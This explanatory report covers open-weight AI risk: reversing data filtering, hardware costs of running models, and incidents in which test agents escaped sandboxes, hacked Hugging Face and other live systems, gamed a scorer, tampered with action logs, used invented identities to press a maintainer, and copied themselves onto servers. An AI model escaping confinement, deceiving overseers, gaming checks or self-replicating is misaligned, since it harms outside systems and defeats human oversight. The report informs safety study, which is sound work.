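In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they had filtered out. At about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model up to the unfiltered model's level, against 0.10 million with filtering alone. That twentyfold improvement compares with a threefold one at 113 million parameters, so the method may work even better in larger models. But 2 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the model's training text.

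Evidence is mixed on whether filtering alone becomes harder to undo as models grow. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing it took slightly less text in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost rose with size but stayed low in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but left their performance on others largely intact. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for no more than about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. This is a practical concern because developers usually publish the weights of specialised biology models.

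All these models are tiny compared with the leading open-weight models. Filtering may also be least suited to hacking, where open models are advancing fastest. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, and they give offensive and defensive hacking as an example. A good programming model needs knowledge of how software fails, and much of that knowledge also helps attackers. Filtering looks more promising for virology because a general-purpose model can do most of its work without advanced knowledge of dangerous viruses.

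*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) objects on political grounds that the same techniques let a developer or government remove information it dislikes. Filtering a public dataset could even affect models whose developers didn't know it had been filtered. Who decides what to remove matters more when the missing knowledge is harder to restore.

Filtering is still worth doing where dangerous knowledge is easy to separate from the rest. An attacker then has to find good data and learn to use it, which will stop some people. On current evidence, filtering isn't enough to justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous without it.

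### When nobody is supervising

Unlike misuse, loss of control doesn't require a person who wants to cause harm. It happens when an AI agent does something its operator didn't intend and the operator can't stop it. The main protections are supervision, limits on what the agent can access, and a reliable way to shut it down.

With a closed model, the developer can provide some of these controls. With an open model, whoever downloads it decides whether to use them. That person may give the agent access to everything for convenience, or may deliberately run it with nobody in charge. Much technical research on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants to stay in control. Filtering training data doesn't make up for the lost controls. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, such as laboratory techniques, but not for a model's general tendencies.

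Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they find no substantial evidence that it does. Z.ai has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though well-known incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, have involved closed companies' agents. Those incidents are only weak evidence that open models are safer in this respect, because OpenAI has staff and systems to monitor its agents, while someone running an agent at home may never notice what it does, or may notice and not tell anyone.

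Some safety researchers worry less about open models because the strongest systems appear inside companies first, so dangerous behaviour should appear there before it reaches the public. Open models also trail closed ones furthest on the long tasks an autonomous agent would have to manage. Both points are reasonable while open models lag, but the early warning works only if companies recognise the behaviour and report it.

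### What people gain from open weights

Much of what makes open models hard to control also makes them useful. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, but this also means no outside company can monitor how the hospital uses it. A business can rely on an open model because no provider can change or retire it, but then no provider can withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

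Some research requires access to the weights, such as interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. AISI's Model Transparency team, for example, uses open models. Publishing weights also lets outsiders check a developer's safety claims. Local developers can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect, and defenders can run a model on their own machines during an attack, as Hugging Face has done.

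Open models can be much cheaper too. AISI used advertised prices to calculate the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Any company with enough hardware can sell access to an open model, which makes it harder for any one supplier to keep prices high. Lambert, who builds open models, also sees them as protection against a few companies controlling a very powerful technology.

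The size of the economic benefit is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of advanced open-weight models, so they had to infer the benefit from research on open science and open-source software.

Developers can provide some of the benefits of open weights without publishing them to everyone, by letting approved researchers study a model closely or allowing only approved users to download it. This preserves much of the research value, though it gives little to people who want to use a model without asking a company's permission. A developer can also delay full release. Z.ai first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it through an API, and published the weights last. Until then, Z.ai could still have changed the model or decided not to release the weights.

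## What hardware does it take to run a capable model outside a controlled service?

Running the strongest open-weight models at a useful speed takes data-centre hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs at least eight of the newest GPUs. Smaller models, some of which score surprisingly well on general tests, can run on a gaming card or a laptop. Someone who has a model's weights can therefore usually get answers from it, but can't run thousands of AI agents without a large and expensive stock of chips.

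### How much memory a model needs

A GPU works fast only with data in its own memory, so memory usually decides which machines can run a model. The requirement is roughly

memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + (conversations × working memory for each)

CodeSOTA's *Which AI model fits your GPU?* (2026) gives the number of bytes: 2 for a parameter stored at 16 bits, 1 at 8 bits and 0.5 at 4 bits. Storing parameters less precisely, known as quantization, saves a lot of memory and usually makes the model slightly worse. For the weights alone, the formula gives:

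| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. A model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on one H100 and leaves 26 GB for conversations. At 4 bits per parameter, it also fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB that cost less than $2,500 in 2025.

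Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 at 4 bits, which would make it 1,400 GB if every weight were stored that way. AMD (2026) measured 1,561 GB, because parts of the model stay at 16 bits and the 4-bit parts need extra numbers to scale them. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so holding the weights takes 20 of them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, so a buyer would spend hundreds of thousands of dollars just to load the model.

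Newer GPUs have more memory, so an operator needs fewer of them. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* describes layouts with 16 or 32 GPUs, depending on the GPU type.

Renting hardware is much easier than buying it. In July 2026, Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, although the official instructions don't list the H100 as suitable. The model was ready eleven minutes after Hyperstack started the software. This was a vendor's demonstration on its own machines, and a beginner would take longer. Still, a competent engineer with a credit card could have a private copy of Kimi K3 running within a day, at a cost of about $1,500 per day.

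### How one server runs many agents

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of its parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In nearly every layer, 16 of 896 experts process each token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, only 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 4%, are active at a time.

This design greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may need different experts and so all of them have to stay loaded. If the model generated one token for each of 64 conversations at the same time, with experts chosen at random, it would use about two-thirds of the experts in a layer.

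A user could get around the memory requirement by leaving the weights on a disk and loading experts as they are needed. At 4 bits, the active parameters for one token take up about 52 GB. A disk that reads 7 GB a second would take more than seven seconds to load them for each token, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer would take most of a day. Someone who wants one answer could tolerate that wait, but it is too slow to be useful for running an agent.

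To produce a token, a GPU has to read the model's active weights from its memory, which often takes longer than the calculation itself. Operators with enough memory therefore use batching, in which the server reads the weights once and uses them for the next token in many users' conversations. This makes a second agent on the same server cost much less to run than the first. The saving is smaller for a mixture-of-experts model, because different conversations use partly different weights, but it is still large once a server is busy.

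Working memory limits how many agents can share a server. A model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already read, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. AMD calculates that a Kimi K3 conversation of a million tokens, the longest the model accepts, takes about 15 GB on each of the server's eight GPUs. The weights take another 205 GB of the roughly 309 GB available on each GPU. On those figures, the server has room for five or six conversations of that length, or more than fifty of 100,000 tokens.

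AMD set its own test server to handle up to 64 short conversations at once, but published no speeds. Fifty agents on one server may each run slowly. Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more GPUs for efficient service, according to Hyperstack.

### Capability on small machines

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open models small enough to run on a single RTX 5090 graphics card. The small models performed as well as the best models had six to twelve months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, updated in July 2025, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024.

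Small models have kept improving since then. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 from the previous August, although only with GPT-5 on its medium reasoning setting. In August 2026, Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that a later version, Qwen3.8 27B, was one point behind GLM-5.2, a model about 28 times its size that Z.ai had released only two months earlier. (Artificial Analysis has revised its index several times, so scores from different dates don't belong on one scale.)

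In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the enthusiast Ahmad Osman forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called the estimate conservative. On this one index, that had almost happened by August 2026.

Most of the improvement comes from newer models that run on hardware people already own. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The best model's score rose from 10 in May 2024 to about 47 in May 2026. Hugging Face describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but doubling the score doesn't mean a model is twice as capable.

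In *Small models, big threats* (2026), RAND researcher Puri used leaderboard results for more than 5,000 open models to measure how large a model had to be to reach a given average score on six tests. The size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. No model on the leaderboard scored above 52%, so the study is better evidence of how quickly models with modest abilities are shrinking than of how quickly the most advanced ones are.

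Consumer hardware is also improving. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that the memory of consumer accelerators grew 126-fold between 2012 and 2025, and that local models could correctly handle 88.7% of the ordinary chat and reasoning queries in its tests. The remaining 11.3% probably include many of the requests that matter most for containment.

### What the scores leave out

Small models store fewer facts than large ones. On a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10, according to Artificial Analysis. A larger model from the same Qwen family scored −30. Longer reasoning doesn't close this gap, because reasoning can't recover a fact the model never stored. Poor recall matters less if the user gives the model a search tool or the right documents.

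Small models also compensate for their size by running longer. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model takes about 29 minutes per task on a newer version of the index, nearly twice the median for comparable models. Its score falls from 20 to 10 with reasoning switched off. An operator who chooses this model to save memory therefore has to accept longer running times.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer than six to twelve months. Artificial Analysis (2026) tried to reduce this problem in September 2026 by dropping a science test that the best models had nearly mastered and giving more weight to private questions.

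*Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that small models are already good enough for most of what a personal agent does, such as scheduling, summarising and calling online services, but that they still fall well short in open-ended scientific reasoning, programming from vague instructions and tasks that need deep knowledge. Those are closer to the abilities that worry people about uncontrolled AI. A good index score from a model running on a gaming card is therefore weak evidence that a model on that card could carry out a long computer break-in or a research project.

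### Access without scale

People with access to a model's published weights still need chips to use its abilities on a large scale. How much protection this offers depends on how much inference a harmful project requires.

Someone who wants help making a weapon may need only a few long answers and some troubleshooting. *Beyond Scaling* puts the speed of small models on recent consumer chips at about 30 to 80 tokens a second, so 50,000 tokens would take less than half an hour even at the slow end. If a small model doesn't know enough, the person can rent the hardware to run Kimi K3 for a day. Computing hardware is therefore no barrier to this kind of use, and the remaining obstacles are outside the computer. For example, a person with a design for a virus still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it.

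Hardware requirements also do little to stop fraud and propaganda. Puri broke real campaigns into pieces of text, speech and images, and measured the computation needed to generate each piece with models of under 30 billion parameters. In one case, a network of 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 divisive tweets in two weeks around the Brexit vote. At 100 tokens each, the tweets total 6.5 million tokens, which a machine producing 30 tokens a second could write in two and a half days.

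Another of Puri's cases was a scam in which criminals impersonated employees of Ubiquiti, a networking company, and stole more than $46 million. Puri assumed ten emails to each of about 1,000 employees. Ten old Nvidia V100 data-centre GPUs would supply more computation than the highest estimate for any campaign in the study, and would cost thousands of dollars second-hand. Puri admits that nobody has fully shown that models this small can run such campaigns well. The study covers only whether criminals could generate enough material, not whether it would fool anyone.

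A sustained cyberattack takes more computation, because an agent may work for hours and fail many times, but an organised group can still afford it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. GLM-5.3 shares its base model with GLM-5.2, so at 4 bits its weights should fit on five H100s. Renting hardware for Kimi K3 continuously at Hyperstack's price would cost about $46,000 a month. That would deter a teenager acting alone, but a gang that earns millions from ransomware could afford it. Hardware would still limit how many targets the gang could attack at once.

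Hardware matters most for AI research by thousands of agents. Suppose one copy of Kimi K3 serves 50 agents and costs $64 an hour. The newest servers have enough memory for that, but Hyperstack's older H100s would probably handle fewer agents. Running 1,000 agents would take 20 copies and cost about $11 million a year. Running 10,000 would take 200 copies, which would need about 1,600 of the newest GPUs and cost about $112 million a year. The agents would also need chips for their experiments, since AI research involves training models.

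A state or a large company could pay for that, but an individual or a small group could not. The hardware would also be hard to hide, because few places have that many chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. The small number of suitable sites would also limit a model that had copied itself onto outside machines, and some proposed rules on chips and cloud services depend on there being so few.

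Chips are sometimes smuggled in large numbers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, enough to run about 160 copies of Kimi K3 at 32 chips a copy. Hardware is therefore a serious but not absolute barrier to running 10,000 uncontrolled agents.

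### Falling costs

This barrier may not last, because inference gets cheaper every year. Thompson (2025) found in *The Price of Progress*, using several years of price data, that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. If that continued, matching the work of the 10,000 agents would cost $11–22 million after one year and $1–4.5 million after two, which a rich individual could afford.

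The hardware needed for a given ability probably falls more slowly than the price. Thompson attributes the fall in price partly to economic forces such as competition, and partly to better chips and more efficient models. Competition lowers what sellers charge but not the number of chips the work takes, so it doesn't help someone who runs a model on their own machines. Even without competition, the cost of a given ability would fall quickly. An ability that needs a data centre today may need a single server in two or three years, and later a desktop computer.

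Large companies benefit from the same savings, and they keep buying more chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about $109 million a day. The 10,000 agents would cost about as much in a year as Anthropic spends in a day. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips across the industry grows about 2.5-fold a year. Someone with a few hundred GPUs can therefore run more and more agents while falling further behind the companies with the most computing power.

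Whether that is reassuring depends on the harm. If the danger is that an uncontrolled group builds a better AI than anyone else, its share of the world's computation matters, and cheaper inference doesn't increase that share. For a pathogen, only the absolute amount of help matters, because a company with a million times as many chips can't undo an answer that someone has already received.

Cyberattacks fall somewhere between the two. Defenders with more computation can find flaws first and write fixes sooner, but the Firefox attacks worked after a fix was written and before it reached users' browsers, and more chips would not have shortened that delay.

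No one has established how many agents an uncontrolled AI research project would need to be dangerous. If fifty good ones were enough, a single server could already run them, and the only protection would be that today's open-weight models aren't capable enough. If it takes tens of thousands, plus chips for their experiments, the hardware needed should prevent small groups from running such a project for at least a few more years.

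## Have AI systems already broken out of the environments meant to confine them?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests that year, though they had an open internet connection and didn't need to escape. Neither company has reported losing any weights, so both could still switch their models off.

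### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model attacks software to retrieve a hidden answer. It had reduced the models' safeguards to find out how much they could do. It hadn't given the agents direct internet access, and it intended them to work independently. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale, did some of it.

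The trouble started during training. On 12 May an agent left a message for others in a shared internal service, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who later responded didn't know how much the agents were communicating. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed a known weakness and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents were back online and in contact with one another.

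The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face itself detected the intruder and announced the attack on 16 July. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

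OpenAI asked METR and the safety group Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. The two groups identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, 700 of which later joined the attack. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers that came from cheating. OpenAI (2026) had at first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but within hours of making contact, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task. Some also worked on altering the records of their own actions. None of this raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of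 the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to defeat.

Very hard tasks seem to have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can, which gave those agents plenty of time to try something else. Some agents judged the hacking unethical and left, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

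The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. Axios reports that they also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Such tampering could have harmed the many people who download them. The agents also got into accounts on other services and an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

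OpenAI paused some of its training and delayed its next model, Astra. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. On 23 July, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the attack as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would require large developers to have a working way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents during the attack, but it didn't know they were attacking anyone.

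### Agents that already had internet access

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published its findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

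Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. The models therefore had some reason to think the systems they found were part of the exercise.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing it would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.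 An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The newest model behaved best, which is mildly encouraging, but each model faced a different task, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three cases. The low rate of six runs in 141,006 also offers little reassurance about how models behave once they get onto the internet, because in most of the tests they never did.

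In a similar case, an OpenAI model that Irregular was testing found credentials and used them to operate a real website. Irregular had again provided internet access by mistake, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

AISI, by contrast, deliberately connected agents to the internet to test what they could do in realistic conditions. UK AISI (2026) found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. So Mythos 5 went outside the limits in at least nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent.

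That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

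Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests before release. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) also lists a Moonshot model among those involved in unauthorised or out-of-scope activity during hacking tests. EDRM warns against treating all these cases as repeats of the same escape, because different things went wrong in each.

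### Did any weights leave?

In these tests, the model runs on GPUs and sends commands to a sandbox, a separate virtual computer that carries them out. When an agent escapes from the sandbox, its commands affect other machines, but the weights stay where they were. If the developer stops running the model, the commands stop too. Programs the agent left elsewhere may keep running, and stolen passwords work until somebody changes them, but the model can no longer plan the next step.

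A model that had copied its weights to outside hardware could keep going after its developer switched off the original. Public accounts of the 2026 incidents describe nothing like that:

| Case | How the agents got outside | Evidence on weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | They broke out of the sandbox | OpenAI names no weights among what the agents took |
| Claude models and three organisations | Testers had left a connection open by mistake | Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out |
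| OpenAI model and a real website | Testers had made the same mistake | Transformer mentions no loss |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests | AISI had allowed internet access | IST and Transformer mention no loss |
| Meta's models | Axios gives no details | Axios gives no details |

Anthropic has the strongest evidence. It tested the models on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so the models had no obvious path to their own weights.

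OpenAI's evidence is less direct. After the attack, it encrypted the research model's weights and cut off researchers' access to them. This shows that OpenAI still had the original weights, but it doesn't rule out a copy. METR and Redwood mostly studied the agents' actions between 7 and 13 July, before the agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July. The investigators also had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. One of those agents had taken part in the hack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Still, the agents' messages and reasoning were about beating a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests they were looking for weights.

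The agents' movement through OpenAI's own network may matter more for containment than the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent that breaks into its developer's systems might get closer to its own weights, which it wouldn't by breaking into another company.

Moonshot publishes the weights of models such as Kimi K3, so a tester who shuts down one misbehaving copy does not stop the copies other people are running.

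### How outsiders classed the incidents

IST rates loss of control from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the mechanisms for controlling an AI have fundamentally failed. It put the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three incidents and AISI's case at Level 2. An incident reaches that level when it moves from a test environment to live systems and several pieces of evidence point to the same worrying behaviour, which in these cases was gaining access or resources without permission.

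The rating depends somewhat on what counts as leaving a test environment. The agents attacked live systems, but they did so during tests. IST considers AISI's case the most worrying because the agent combined hacking with manipulating a real person.

An automated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), puts more weight on the test set-up. It attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments, though it doesn't represent the OECD's official view. Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest different remedies. Developers need better test environments if the set-up is the problem, but these will only help for a while if the problem is the models' behaviour.

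### Careless testing or failing containment?

Security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the attack a major failure of operational security. Engineers have dealt with broken sandboxes for more than 30 years, so they design modern ones assuming that somebody will eventually get out, with further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. OpenAI instead let every agent reach a shared component with network access.

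Some of OpenAI's later tests support this view. Models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but hadn't switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

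That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue after the June alert.

IST found that in all the incidents it studied, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some path to the internet. Developers can fix all three, at least in their own tests.

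Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Developers can strengthen their sandboxes, but she predicts that in six months the agents will be much more capable and, if they have the same motives, will look for new weaknesses. Earlier OpenAI models had given up at the same obstacle in the sandbox, which fits her prediction. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* similarly argues that computer security will probably take years to become strong enough for containment, while AI advances much faster.

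OpenAI's training may have encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their intended tools didn't work, and some received rewards for it. One agent exploited a flaw to get at the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and earned a high reward. Another OpenAI model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post its work publicly on GitHub, although it had been told to post only to Slack.

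Training models to behave well hasn't reliably prevented this. Transformer points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules that forbid their models from deceiving people, and that the models in AISI's tests had been through that training.

Careless testing explains Anthropic's three incidents well, since they all depended on a connection that was not supposed to exist, but it only partly explains the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. A better design would have limited the damage and monitoring would have shortened the attack, so developers can probably prevent a very similar attack. Preventing every future escape will be much harder if more capable models still look for ways around their limits.

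A developer's repairs also protect only the models it runs. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

### What developers plan to do next time

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. Automated alerts go to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically.

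Thirty minutes would be a large improvement on July, when eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's alert. But agents can still take many actions in half an hour. Hugging Face counted 17,600 in four and a half days, an average of about 80 every thirty minutes.

The new system also depends on records that the agents can't change. In July the agents were already trying to tamper with logs of their own actions, though their aim was to fool the scorer. The secrets they read included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent trying to avoid human investigators could have made better use of the log tampering and the credentials.

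Anthropic plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and check outside testing companies more rigorously. It also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have stopped Claude from going online. Such instructions would help with a model that misunderstands its situation, but not with one that knowingly breaks the rules.

OpenAI is also tightening access to model weights, since none of its other measures would reach a copy running elsewhere.

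## Could a model copy itself to outside machines and keep running there?

AI models can already copy themselves onto poorly defended computers when someone tells them to. In tests that Palisade Research published in May 2026, an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU succeeded in a third of its attempts. There is no public evidence of a model doing this on its own initiative outside a test. Researchers have barely begun to study whether the copies would survive attempts to remove them.

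Any model might self-replicate by setting up a working copy of itself on another machine, but only a closed model can exfiltrate itself, because an open model's weights are already public.

### Early tests

The first tests of the whole process gave the model access to the machine it had to copy itself to. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) told 32 models to copy themselves and gave each ten tries. A try counted as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original and answered requests. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

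None of these models was among the best of its time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on related skills and concluded that the risk was minimal. Pan and colleagues attributed part of the difference in findings to the software around the model, which in their tests made the model plan three steps ahead. But their task was also mostly system administration, since the models had no real defences to get past.

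The researchers used open-weight models because an agent that runs on a closed model can copy its own software to another machine, but not the model itself. The copy still has to send every request to the developer's servers, so it stops working if the developer cuts it off.

The UK's AI Security Institute instead tested the necessary skills separately. Its RepliBench tasks cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it and staying there. In one task a model must pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it must buy computing time from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

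Those models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies or keeping access to a machine. The Institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model would have to complete all the stages in order, undetected. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time, even if nobody were looking for it.

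### Breaking in first

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the stages together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Their agents had to break into a server, copy a model's weights and the agent software onto it, and get the new copy to answer. Each agent received one written instruction at the start and no further help.

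| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Took control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | Its own | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Its own | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Its own | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5 122B's | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5 122B's | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 122B's | 97% | 81% |

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. When those runs are included, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 73% of runs, Qwen3.6 27B in 27% and Qwen3.5 122B in 7%. But refusals were inconsistent, with Qwen3.5 122B refusing in 62% of runs against one server and in none against another.

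All three Claude models broke in almost every time, so the improvement from 6% to 81% in nine months came from installing the copy more reliably. Models were weak at copying themselves onto new hardware in the Institute's 2025 tests, but by early 2026 the best closed models had largely overcome this weakness, at least on simple targets.

Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so it installed another company's open model instead of copying itself. Its 81% result therefore measures how well it can set up an AI on a machine it has just broken into, and is not evidence that it could get its own weights away from Anthropic.

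Qwen3.6 27B copied itself, and its copies could do the same. In one run it started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. The chain of four machines took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

These targets were easy. Each server had a single simple flaw and no defences, and it stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. Every server also had a GPU large enough for the model. Air and colleagues told the agent which machine to attack and what to do there. They think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding such servers that are badly protected and reachable from the internet. But they didn't train any model for the task or tune the software to suit it, and someone with bad intentions could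 do both.

### Copying onto household devices

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from spreading across cheap internet-connected devices, without needing GPU servers.

As a first step, the researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. It ran at only 0.39 tokens a second, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about seven hours. The researchers set up the system themselves.

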